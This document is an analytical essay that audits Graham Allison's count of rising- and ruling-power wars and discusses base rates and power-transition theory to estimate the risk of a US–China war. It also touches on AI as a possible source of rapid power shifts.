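# Using the History of Great-Power Transitions to Estimate the Risk of US–China War under AI Competition

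## The question and the ideas behind it

At a summit in Beijing on 14 May 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, asked the American president, Donald Trump, whether their two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap". The phrase refers to the danger of war between a ruling power, the leading state, and a rising power, a state gaining strength fast enough to threaten the ruling power's position. The question appears near the top of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Trump did not address it in his opening reply. In the transcript from Senate Democrats, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026), he praises Xi and promises a relationship "better than ever before". Xi returned to the phrase at the White House on 24 September, saying, "The Thucydides Trap can be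 overcome." Just before that line, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the speech, he asked that the two militaries keep talking and improve their crisis channels.

Xi has used the phrase since at least 2014, according to The Straits Times' *What is the Thucydides Trap and why did Xi raise it*, but not always in the same way. In Seattle in 2015, he said that no such trap existed but that major countries might create one for themselves by repeatedly miscalculating, as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chinese State Narratives Will Adapt to Trump 2.0*. His motives are disputed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is US War With China Inevitable?* treats the phrase as rhetoric in terms that Americans understand, while American hawks see it as a ruse to delay a conflict until the balance of power is more even. A leader who wanted peace and a leader who wanted time would both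 say that the trap can be overcome, so his saying so should barely change an estimate of the risk of war.

### Thucydides' sentence and Allison's use of it

Thucydides was an Athenian general who wrote the history of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), which Athens and Sparta fought for the leadership of Greece. He sets aside the two sides' public complaints and gives what he considers the truest reason for the war. In the most familiar English translation, the rise of Athens and the fear it aroused in Sparta "made war inevitable". Hindustan Times' *Xi warned Trump against the ‘Thucydides Trap’* calls this a very loose rendering and offers a more literal one: "Athens becoming great caused the Spartans to fear, and compelled towards war." Because "compelled" has no object, Thucydides may have meant that the growth of Athens compelled the Spartans, both sides, or the whole situation. He then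 narrates the events before the war in detail, including many points at which they might have gone differently.

The difference between inevitability and compulsion matters for a forecast because an inevitable war has a probability of 100%, which leaves nothing to estimate. Compulsion makes war more likely for as long as the pressure lasts, and the difficulty is in estimating by how much.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, coined the phrase "Thucydides Trap". He popularised it in articles from 2012 and in a 2017 book, as The Heritage Foundation's *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* recounts. He generalised Thucydides' remark about one war by looking through the past 500 years for rising powers that had threatened ruling ones. He counted 16 cases, of which 12 ended in war. In CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*, he calls war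 likely but says it would "obviously be wrong" to call it inevitable, a claim that press summaries sometimes attribute to him.

Mint's *Thucydides Trap explained* rightly warns that the 75% rate of war, 12 cases in 16, is not a prediction of the chance of war between the United States and China. Which cases belong on the list is disputed. The rate also isn't tied to any period of time, and it doesn't explain why 12 pairs fought and the other four did not.

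### Three theories of power and war

For the "why" there are three families of theory, and each of them points to different things to measure.

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that, together with its allies, runs an international order that suits it. Industrial growth strengthens some of the states below. Many of these are content with the order, and Organski did not expect them to fight over it. He expected trouble from a large, dissatisfied state during a power transition, the period in which a challenger approaches, reaches or passes the strength of the leading state. In his theory, danger therefore peaks around parity, or rough equality of strength. Believers in the balance of power had argued that equality keeps the peace because neither side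 can count on winning. Applying Organski's theory requires measuring both relative strength and dissatisfaction, and dissatisfaction is much harder to measure. Organski also usually expected the challenger to attack, whereas Thucydides wrote of fear in Sparta, the ruling power.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that a state at the height of its strength shapes rules, borders and prestige to its own advantage. Over time its rivals grow, the cost of upholding the order rises, and the order no longer matches the distribution of power. In the past, he argued, a hegemonic war usually resolved this mismatch. Such a war involves most of the great powers and decides which state leads the international system. He took the Peloponnesian War as the model and put the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars in the same class. These are only a handful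 of wars in about 2,400 years, too few for a precise rate. They were also far larger than, say, a month of naval fighting near Taiwan.

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree beforehand on roughly what war would bring them and avoid the destruction. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the losses from fighting would be *c*<sub>A</sub> for A and *c*<sub>B</sub> for B. By fighting, A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore do better than war under any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, that range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Such a range exists whether or not the two states are equally strong, so the balance of strength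 cannot explain a war by itself. Something must keep the states from finding a bargain or from trusting it. Fearon's main candidates were private information, which leaders have reason to misrepresent, and the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit strength it will have later. Because of the commitment problem, a ruling power that expects to be much weaker in ten years may choose preventive war, which is begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger rather than to forestall an imminent attack.

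Organski and Fearon disagree about whether a slow overtaking is dangerous. Organski holds that parity with a dissatisfied challenger is dangerous however gradually it comes. Fearon argues that a gradual shift lets states adjust their bargain year by year, and that the danger lies in a large, rapid shift. Anyone who picks past cases to compare with the United States and China takes a side in this disagreement, knowingly or not.

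### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

A family wants to know how likely its new boiler is to break down. Their plumber has fitted 100 boilers of the same make and followed each for ten years, and 20 broke down in that time. In forecasting terms, the 100 boilers are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, here 20% over ten years.

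The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance of at least one breakdown within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A boiler with a 20% chance of breaking down within ten years has a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year. At the same rate, its chance of breaking down within 25 years is about 43%. Multiplying the ten-year figure by two and a half would give 50%, which is too high because it applies the risk of a first breakdown to boilers that have already broken down.

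Now suppose the family lives in a town with hard water. Of the plumber's 100 boilers, 25 are in such towns, and ten of those broke down. The base rate for this smaller class is 40%, twice the first figure. This class matches the family's situation more closely, but it has only a quarter as many cases. Two breakdowns more or fewer would move its rate by eight percentage points, compared with two points for the full set. No formula picks the right class, so the person making the estimate has to weigh how closely each class matches against how many cases it contains, and explain the choice.

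The hazard rate can also change over time. Old boilers fail more often than new ones, and if Organski is right, the risk of war rises as the challenger nears parity. A constant rate is a convenient first assumption, but analysts should drop it when there is evidence against it.

### The event, the pair and the time span

Allison judged war "likely" but did not specify a time span or how large a conflict must be to count as war, so readers who agree with him may be agreeing with very different claims.

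The risk of war depends partly on the period considered. If the chance that a US–China war begins were 1% a year (a number for illustration only), it would be about 10% over ten years, 22% over 25 and 63% over a century. Someone with this one belief could therefore call war either unlikely or likely.

Which pair of states a rate covers matters as much. Five great powers form ten possible pairs. If each pair had a 0.2% chance of starting a war in a given year, and the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one pair would do so would be about 2%, or ten times the figure for the United States and China alone. Real pairs are not independent, since alliances can pull several of them into the same war, so the true multiple would be lower. A rate for "great-power war" therefore can't be applied to the United States and China until someone has worked out their share of it.

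Then there is the event itself. In May, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi warned that if the two governments mishandled the question of Taiwan, their countries would have "clashes and even conflicts". Those can be very different in size, and four events in particular are easy to run together:

| Event | What counts | A past example |
|---|---|---|
| US–China clash | Violence between the two countries' forces, with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths | None of note in recent decades; for another pair, the fight between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the Galwan valley in 2020 |
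| US–China war | Direct fighting between the two, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | Korea, 1950–53 |
| Any great-power war | The same threshold, for any two or more great powers | The Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 |
| World war | Fighting among most of the great powers | 1914–18 and 1939–45 |

A US–China war is by definition a great-power war, so a great-power war is at least as likely as a US–China war. A US–China war could grow into a world war, but would not necessarily do so. American and Chinese soldiers killed one another in very large numbers for more than two years in Korea, and no world war followed. A world war could also begin between other states.

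The question to answer is the second of these: how likely is a war in which American and Chinese forces fight each other directly, with at least 1,000 battle deaths between them? It covers two periods, wars that begin within 10 years after the end of 2026 and wars that begin within 25 years.

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths is conventional, and Correlates of War (COW) uses it too. Most statistical studies rely on this academic project's lists of wars and state capabilities since 1816, so a forecaster can compare past rates with the present question without converting between definitions. A lower threshold would include clashes that are harder to count consistently across two centuries, and a much higher one would leave only world wars, which are too rare to yield a usable rate. The ten-year period is short enough to bear on decisions governments are making now, and the longer one is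 needed because power transitions tend to take decades.

The definition excludes some conflicts that a reader might expect it to include. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not count if the United States only sent weapons, however many people died. An exchange of fire between the two navies would not count if they lost a frigate and stopped. Cyberattacks of any scale would not count if they caused no battle deaths. But an American aircraft carrier has about 5,000 people on board, so the loss of one could pass the threshold within hours.

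### Why AI enters

The two governments already discuss AI. At the White House, Xi called both countries leading nations in AI and asked that its development stay under human control. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump named "superintelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, as Yang and Wang (2026) reported in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* for the state news agency. *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) lists AI among the subjects on which the two countries remain deeply divided.

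AI belongs in the estimate for a different reason, which is that some people expect it to shift power between states faster than any past change did. For example, a challenger that starts with half the leader's output and grows at 5% a year, while the leader grows at 2%, reaches parity in about 24 years. That gives the two governments a generation to adjust to each other. If a new technology raised the challenger's growth to 17%, parity would come in about five years, well inside the ten-year window.

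Nothing so far shows that AI will do this, or for which country. If the gains went mainly to the United States, China would be the state with reason to fear the future, reversing the usual roles in Thucydides' sentence. But a shift on that scale would weaken the comparison with past transitions, nearly all of which were much slower. Fearon's commitment problem is also hardest to solve when power shifts quickly.

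## Auditing the Harvard tally of rising and ruling powers

Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 cases comes from a team he led at Harvard's Belfer Center. The center's *Resources and Methodology* sets out the procedure. The team began with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and surveys by political scientists, including Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics*. It noted every contest between a major rising power and a major ruling power since 1500 that these works described, then compared their views with leading accounts of each case. Where historians differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*.

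In this design, the supposed cause of war is a "rapid shift" in the balance of power between a ruling power and a rival that could displace it. The ruling power may lead only a region, as the Habsburgs did in sixteenth-century Europe, or only one domain, as Britain did at sea in the nineteenth century. The team uses COW's threshold for war, which it states as 1,000 deaths a year. It doesn't specify how large or fast a shift must be, and it concedes that scholars don't agree on how to measure national power. It nevertheless says that it avoids the standard problems of selection bias because it sought "the entire universe of cases" rather than a sample.

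The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* gives a short history of each case. The last column below is an interpretation of those histories, and some entries are debatable.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome | First to attack or declare war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war | – |
| First half of 16th century | France | Habsburgs | War | France (ruling), through allies |
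| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War | Ottoman Empire (rising) |
| First half of 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | War | Sweden (rising) |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War | England (rising) |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | War | France (ruling) |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Great Britain | France | War | France (rising) |
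| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | War | France and Britain (ruling) |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War | France (ruling) |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War | Japan (rising), both times |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war | – |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War | Germany (rising) |
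| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | War | Germany (rising) |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War | Japan (rising) |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war | – |
| 1990s to present | Britain and France | Germany | No war | – |

Each row in the tally is one rivalry, regardless of how many wars it contained. The row for France and Britain after 1689 covers four wars, while the Second World War appears in two rows. The rows also cover very different lengths of time. The Ottoman row runs from 1526 to 1699, and most pairs of hostile neighbours would fight at some point in 173 years.

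The list has changed over time. Open to Debate, an American debating organisation, quotes an earlier count by Allison of 11 wars in 15 cases. The bank Investec reproduces a list of 16 cases, credited to the Belfer Center, that has a contest between the Soviet Union and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s in place of the Portugal–Spain case. Both cases were peaceful, so the total is still 12 wars in 16, but if the list is meant to include every case, adding one is no reason to remove another.

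### Checking the cases

It is hard to argue that Japan threatened to displace the United States in 1941. Angus Maddison's historical estimates put Japanese output in 1940 at less than a quarter of American output. Japan wanted an empire in East Asia, and the United States stood in its way, first by defending the "Open Door" order in the region and then, in August 1941, with an oil embargo. The case belongs on the list only if the position at stake was leadership in the western Pacific. (The case file lists the contested domain as land and sea power in Europe, evidently by mistake.) That reading is reasonable, and it makes the case more like a present-day fight over Taiwan than most of the others are. But the same regional standard is loose enough to admit Sweden, whose army grew from 15,000 to 45,000 men between 1590 and 1630 but which had no prospect of replacing the Habsburgs across Europe.

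Japan fought two different ruling powers, China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. The tally counts these wars as one case, but nothing in the team's definition requires that. Counting them separately gives 13 wars in 17 cases.

The histories in the case file also mention rivalries that the tally does not count as separate cases. Spain's rivalry with a rising France in the early 1600s led to open war from 1635 to 1659. The Belfer Center team describes Germany's rivalry with a rising Russia before 1914 as a second Thucydides Trap. Counting both would bring the tally to 14 wars in 18 cases.

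Reunified Germany is the weakest of the four peaceful cases. Britain, France and Germany have been NATO allies throughout, and Germany chose not to build armed forces to match its economy. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, questions why the list counts this shift among allies but omits the American takeover of France's role in Indochina. Removing the German case raises the share of cases that ended in war from 75% to 80%, so correcting the list can make history look less peaceful.

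Portugal and Spain had also fought from 1475 to 1479, shortly before the period the team counts as peaceful. The team explains in a note that Portugal was pursuing an inheritance, the throne of Castile, rather than trying to hold down a rising rival. That distinction is fair, but the team doesn't apply it consistently. It counts the wars of the Spanish and Austrian successions, which were also about inheritances, as part of the contest between France and Britain.

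### Who started the wars, and why

The rising power moved first in eight of the 12 rivalries that ended in war, according to the reading in the table. The case file does not support Investec's claim that the established power has usually started these wars. The eight cases fit Organski, who expected the challenger to attack, better than they fit Thucydides' remark about fear in Sparta.

The labels can mislead, though, as in the case of 1914. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*, the Rutgers political scientist Jack Levy agrees with Chan that Germany mainly feared the growth of Russia. Germany's naval race with Britain was basically over by 1911–12. Russia's army was on course to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917, according to the case file, and new railways were cutting the time Russia needed to mobilise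 from six weeks to two. On this account, Germany was the established power on the Continent and fought a preventive war against a rising neighbour. The share of cases that ended in war stays at 75%, but the tally of first moves becomes seven by rising powers and five by ruling ones, and the case now illustrates Fearon's commitment problem instead of a challenger's ambition.

Fear of the future also drove states that the list classes as rising. Gustavus Adolphus, the Swedish king, told his nobles in 1627 that the Catholic powers were coming closer "as one wave follows another". Japan's leaders in 1941 believed that any power not rising was declining. To judge which side might start a US–China war, it is therefore more useful to ask which government expects its position to worsen than which has been growing faster.

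Showing that the rivalry caused the war is harder. The Franco-Prussian War fits the theory most closely. Prussia had a third of France's population in 1820 and, after the annexations of the 1860s, almost four-fifths by 1870. Its iron and steel production rose from half of France's to more than France's in ten years. France declared war while it still thought it could win. Even in this case, the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck provoked the war because he wanted to use it to unite the German states.

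The French Revolutionary Wars fit less well. They began in 1792 between France and Austria, after Austria and Prussia had threatened to intervene on behalf of Louis XVI. Britain joined after the revolutionaries executed the king. British leaders feared both French armies and revolution, and the case file does not separate the two fears.

The Second World War in Europe is poor evidence that rapid shifts in the balance of power produce wars, because the intention to fight produced the shift. Germany built 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235 in 1938, a build-up Hitler ordered because he intended to conquer territory. Economic growth is a better test than rearmament because governments seek it whether or not they plan to fight.

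### The Korean War

The United States and China have already fought a war, which the Harvard list omits. Chinese troops entered Korea in October 1950 and fought American-led forces until the armistice of July 1953. More than 33,000 Americans died in battle, and Chinese deaths were several times higher. The Belfer Center team mentions Korea only as a proxy war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It codes that pair as peaceful because their militaries avoided overt conflict. That coding is sound. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, but only about 300 Soviets died.

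Historians and political scientists disagree on whether the Korean War was a great-power war. COW lists China as a major power from 1950, and Levy's catalogue of great-power wars includes Korea. The claim that no great powers have fought since 1945 is true only if China was not yet a great power. That is arguable, since China had little industry and had just come out of a civil war, but its army drove American forces out of North Korea within weeks, which few states of the time could have done.

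The Korean War might not count as a transition, because China in 1950 was nowhere near displacing the United States as the world's leading state. But the tally includes Sweden and Japan by a regional standard, and by that standard China could qualify as a new power contesting American dominance in north-east Asia. Adding the case gives 13 wars in 17. Treating China as part of the Soviet camp and recoding the Cold War as a war would instead give 13 in 16, but this is a stretch because the Chinese and Soviet governments each made their own decisions about whether to fight.

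The war is relevant to a forecast about the United States and China even if China was then neither a great power nor a rising one. An analyst who leaves it out of the count of transitions should still include it in the record of relations between the two countries.

### The critics and Allison's replies

Hanania makes three criticisms. The first is that the definitions are too vague to determine what counts as a case. For example, they don't settle whether a 20% fall in one state's GDP lead over another would count if it took ten years, or if it took 50. Two careful researchers could therefore produce different lists, and one researcher could favour the cases that suit the theory without noticing.

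He then objects that the tally considers only one variable, the balance of power. Since 1500, populations have become far richer, and governments have gained fast communication, satellites that show them one another's forces, and nuclear weapons. If any of these changes makes war less likely, the share of cases that ended in war over the past five centuries is too high an estimate for today.

He also criticizes the team for picking pairs that were already antagonists. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. Japan's economic rise after 1945, for example, does not count as a trap under Allison's definition because Japan did not become militarily assertive.

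Because the Harvard tally lists rivals, it is a severely biased guide to what happens when one state outgrows another, but it is closer to what is needed if the question starts from the existing rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Hanania replies that rivalry is a choice. The United States could decide that it no longer wants its military position in East Asia, and a method that takes the rivalry as given cannot be used to assess that option.

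The choice of source books may bias the tally further towards war. One of the team's guides was Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, and the subtitle of Kennedy's book is *Economic Change and Military Conflict from 1500 to 2000*. Books about war describe the rivalries that led to it. A power shift that both sides accepted without a crisis gives historians less to write about, so a team working from such books is more likely to miss it.

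Chan objects to how the theory explains events. According to DiCicco and colleagues, he argues that rising powers do not always want to change the international order and ruling powers are not always content with it, so both must be established case by case. He also worries that belief in the trap could be self-fulfilling, if leaders who expect a rising power to be hostile treat it as hostile. His *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* describes the 16 cases as ones in which the rising state reached parity with the ruling state or overtook it. Harvard also counts cases in which the rising state only threatened to displace the ruling one. Japan in 1941 and the Soviet Union never caught up with the American economy, so the list cannot show what happens at parity.

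Levy adds that power shifts within a region may work differently from shifts in the global system, and that few analysts specify which they are studying. The case file gives a domain for each contest. Seven of these descriptions include the word "global", and four of those seven contests (57%) ended in war, compared with eight of the other nine (89%). If 1914 moves to the regional group, as Levy's account suggests, the figures become three of six and nine of ten. The groups are very small, but the gap between them is larger than most single corrections to the list would produce. The United States and China compete over both the western Pacific and global leadership, so neither group is obviously the right comparison.

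Allison's team replies to the charge of selection bias that it looked for every case, and that one cannot select unfairly from a complete set. But the set may be incomplete, because the team has been looking for additional cases in a second phase and lists 14 candidates on its website. Hanania reports that seven of them ended in war, so adding all 14 would give 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. Some candidates may not meet the original definition, since the second phase deliberately extends to regional contests and less-than-major powers. However, several of the original 16 cases are also regional contests.

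In an appendix to his book, as Hanania quotes it, Allison answers "Agreed" to the complaint that 16 cases are too few to support laws or to be useful to social scientists. He says that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to "create a data set for statisticians". Hanania considers this the wrong concession, since 16 well-chosen cases can be informative and the problem is how the team chose them.

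The concession is also hard to reconcile with how Allison has used the figure. In his 2015 essay for *The Atlantic*, republished by the Belfer Center as *The Thucydides Trap*, he wrote that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". He thereby treats 12 in 16 as a probability of war between the United States and China. He also writes that the four peaceful cases hold lessons and that use of the list does not depend on sample size.

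### Two other attempts at the count

Graduate students and faculty at New York University tried to replicate the Harvard study using the same research question, variables, method and literature, but they found 21 cases instead of 16. This is direct evidence for Hanania's complaint about definitions, because if the rules were clear, a second team using the same literature should have produced much the same list.

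The NYU team excluded three contests from its war share: the Habsburgs against France, England against the Habsburgs and France, and Britain against France. It judged these to be mainly dynastic or religious quarrels, which it said do not apply to the United States and China. Of the 18 remaining cases, 12 ended in war, or 66.7%. Removing the two matching cases from Harvard's list leaves ten wars in 14 cases, or 71.4%.

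The team removed cases from the Harvard list inconsistently. It kept Sweden, which fought as the Protestants' champion in the Thirty Years' War, and the Ottoman–Habsburg wars, which began with a disputed succession in Hungary. Without these two cases, the share falls to eight wars in 12 cases, or 66.7%. A strict rule would also remove the peaceful case of Portugal and Spain, which avoided war largely because both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. No one has comparable authority over Washington and Beijing. Removing that case too gives eight wars in 11 cases, or 72.7%.

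The NYU team regards its percentage as provisional. Only two of its 21 cases fall within what it calls the rules-based order, the period most relevant to the United States and China, and neither led to direct war. The team would also rather measure the quality of relations between the two states than whether they went to war, because relations can deteriorate badly without war. The study is on a website last updated in September 2025, and the team reports no peer review, so the study is best treated as an informal check on Harvard's list.

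In "Graceful Decline?" (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied how great powers responded when they fell in the ranking by GDP. They found 18 such declines since 1870. In 11 to 15 of them, the declining power retrenched, meaning it cut military spending, gave up commitments or relied more on allies.

This design avoids the selection problem that Hanania found in Harvard's list. GDP determines which cases are included, so a decline that provoked no quarrel counts as much as one that led to a world war. The result is evidence against the idea that declining powers usually respond aggressively. But it doesn't show how often decline ends peacefully, because a state can retrench and still end up at war, as Britain did when it gave way to the United States in the Americas before 1914 and then fought Germany. Almost all of the 18 declines also involved states below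 the top of the ranking, which had less to lose than the United States does now.

### How far the share moves

Correcting one or two cases leaves Harvard's share of rivalries that ended in war between about 71% and 81%. Critics can get a much lower number only by changing the kind of case they count, chiefly by restricting the list to recent decades. The 75% figure is therefore fairly stable for the kind of rivalry the Harvard team looked for, most of them European and from before 1945, but we can't use it to determine whether the US–China rivalry is of that kind.

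| Version of the list | Wars | Cases | War share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's list as published | 12 | 16 | 75.0% |
| Remove Japan in 1941 | 11 | 15 | 73.3% |
| Remove reunified Germany | 12 | 15 | 80.0% |
| Remove both | 11 | 14 | 78.6% |
| Split Japan's wars with China and Russia | 13 | 17 | 76.5% |
| Add Spain–France and Germany–Russia | 14 | 18 | 77.8% |
| Restore Soviet Union–Japan | 12 | 17 | 70.6% |
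| Count the war of 1475–79 between Portugal and Castile | 13 | 16 | 81.3% |
| Add the Korean War as a US–China case | 13 | 17 | 76.5% |
| Remove two dynastic or religious cases, as NYU does | 10 | 14 | 71.4% |
| Remove four such cases | 8 | 12 | 66.7% |
| NYU's own list after its removals | 12 | 18 | 66.7% |
| Add all 14 of Harvard's candidate cases | 19 | 30 | 63.3% |
| Contests with a global domain only | 4 | 7 | 57.1% |
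| Regional contests only | 8 | 9 | 88.9% |
| Cases since about 1950, with Harvard's candidates (Hanania) | 1 | 7 | 14.3% |

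## Checking whether the war rate holds outside Europe

In 11 of the 16 Harvard cases, the ruling and rising powers were all European, and nine of those 11 ended in war (82%). The other five involved the Ottoman Empire, Japan or the United States, and three of them ended in war (60%). Only one case, the United States against Japan, had no European power on either side. These groups are too small to show that Europe was unusually warlike, but the overall war rate of 75% could still reflect conditions in Europe more than the effect of rising powers.

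Three features of Europe between 1500 and 1945 could have raised the war rate. It contained several states of similar strength, so a modest gain could make one of them a threat to its neighbours. Many borders were contested, and armies could march across them. For much of the period rulers also held territory by inheritance, so when a king died without an heir, several states could go to war over his lands, regardless of which state was rising. If these conditions caused most of the wars, similar shifts of power elsewhere should have led to war less often.

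### Kang and Ma's evidence from East Asia

The political scientists David Kang and Xinru Ma think that power transitions in East Asia did not follow the Western pattern. They set out this view in a 2018 article, "Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia". In *Thought Games About China* (2020), Kang complained that a representative set of the best recent books on power transitions dealt with the Western experience. He and Ma extended their argument to 1,500 years of history in a 2024 book, *Beyond Power Transitions*. They claim that almost every change of regime in East Asia before the twentieth century began with internal challenges, and that relations between states stayed stable because the states agreed on who ranked where.

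Ma and Kang call this agreement a "common conjecture", defined by "mutually accepted rank-order roles and statuses" (quoted in Open Letters Review's *Beyond Power Transitions by Xinru Ma & David C. Kang*). Korea, for example, regularly sent tribute missions to the Chinese court to acknowledge China's superior rank, and in return a proper emperor was supposed to leave Korea intact. They argue that when two states share such an understanding, their relations can be stable whatever the balance of strength.

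The count usually cited for this peace comes from *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of Kang's earlier book *East Asia Before the West* (2010). Kang finds only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841, an average of one every 237 years. They were China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592.

The figure depends heavily on a coding rule. Kang counts a war only if both sides were "Sinicized", meaning settled states that had adopted Chinese writing, bureaucracy and Confucian ideas. In *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (2017), Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist at Notre Dame, points out that Kang's own table lists six major wars in the period, or one every 79 years. The rule excludes the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea, the conquest of Xinjiang and the Opium War. Hui also finds the labels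 inconsistent, since Kang treats the Manchus as nomads when they invade Korea and as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang. Even under Kang's rule, she would add a third war, the failed Chinese invasion of Vietnam in 1788–89. She grants that three wars in 474 years would still be very few.

The claim about internal collapse is weaker. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Kang said that the Tang, Ming and Qing dynasties in China and the Silla, Goryeo and Joseon dynasties in Korea all fell mainly for internal reasons. But Joseon rule ended when Japan annexed Korea in 1910, after fighting both China and Russia for control of the peninsula. In the 660s, Tang China and Silla conquered two older Korean kingdoms, Paekche and Koguryo.

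Internal and external causes also overlap. Hui describes how the Sui dynasty's campaigns against Koguryo, from 598 to 614, took so much grain, labour and livestock from the peasants that they rebelled and the dynasty fell. A list of regime changes would record this as an internal collapse, although a war of choice helped cause it. The list also can't be used to calculate how often a shift in power led to war, the number needed here, because a regime can fall from within whether its rivals go to war or stay at peace.

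### The Mongols, Hideyoshi and the Manchus

Three large wars look like exceptions to the peaceful picture, and Kang and Ma discuss all of them.

The first case is the Mongol conquest of Song China, completed in 1279. Kang told ChinaTalk that it resembles a power transition on the surface but that the Song defeated themselves. China had about 50 million people and the Mongols perhaps one million. Song leaders were so focused on recovering the Sixteen Prefectures, northern lands held by the rival Liao dynasty, that they overlooked the greater danger and even sought an alliance with the Mongols. Population, however, is a poor measure of Mongol strength, since the Mongols had already overrun much of Eurasia. The Song's mistakes may explain why they lost, but a fast-rising military power still attacked an established one, which is all that Harvard's method would require.

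The Imjin War of 1592–98 is better evidence for Kang and Ma's argument. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just unified Japan, demanded passage through Korea to attack Ming China and invaded when Korea refused. He mobilised 300,000 men, according to Kang. Japan was much weaker than China, and Kang finds almost no record that Hideyoshi weighed the balance of power. He may have wanted status, or foreign plunder to keep his newly subdued lords loyal. Korea also did not join Japan against China, though simple balance-of-power reasoning might suggest that it would side with the weaker state.

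So parity did not cause the Imjin War. But Organski's theory also includes dissatisfaction, and a ruler who sets out to conquer China is plainly dissatisfied. JNU IR Society's *Understanding Power Transitions in Asia and Eurocentrism in International Relations Theory* (2022), a student society's account of a discussion of the 2018 article, objects that Kang and Ma treat power transition theory as if it concerned strength alone. The war is also a problem for their own theory, because the shared understanding of rank failed to stop it. The 2024 book explains the war as a dispute over that understanding. This is plausible but hard to test, because no outcome could count against the theory if peace is taken to show that states agreed on rank and war to show that they didn't.

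Whether the Manchu conquest counts as a war between a rising and a ruling power depends largely on the starting date. According to JNU IR Society, the 2018 article dates the Ming–Qing transition to 1644–83 and attributes it mostly to a power vacuum. Chinese rebels took Beijing in 1644, the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself, and the Manchus moved in. Neither Korea nor Japan tried to seize Chinese territory. But Kang's earlier table dates the conquest from 1618, so the Manchus had been fighting the Ming for 26 years before the vacuum appeared.

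The Imjin War also helped create that vacuum. Defending Korea cost the Ming more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of state income, according to figures Hui cites from the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang. Higher taxes fed rebellions, and the weakened dynasty could not hold off the Manchus.

Counting these three wars as Harvard would count them raises its war rate to 15 of 19 (79%). Kang and Ma argue that China has already completed a peaceful power transition in East Asia by overtaking Japan, whose economy it passed in 2010. This may be a case to add, which would return the rate to 75% (15 of 20). It is not a clean case, because Japan had the protection of an American alliance, and the United States, not Japan, was the leading military power in the region.

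### Agreed rank or the cost of conquest

Ilari Mäkelä, one of the ChinaTalk interviewers, put the central objection to Kang. East Asia may have been peaceful because nobody could challenge China, and Japan attacked once it had industrialised and could do so. If so, centuries of peace between China and its smaller neighbours would not be evidence of what happens when a challenger catches up.

Kang replied that Japan never matched China in population, resources or military capacity, and that it expanded largely to survive in a world that Western empires dominated. But if Japan's rise wasn't a transition, the region's modern history contains hardly any transitions before China overtook Japan, and we can't conclude from the old peace that transitions tend to end peacefully. When the other interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that the stable imbalance made the shared understanding possible,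 Kang agreed. He described Europe as multipolar and Asia as a system with one massive power.

That concession brings him close to Organski, whose theory would roughly predict a long peace under Chinese dominance. The East Asian record is better evidence against balance-of-power theory than against Organski's.

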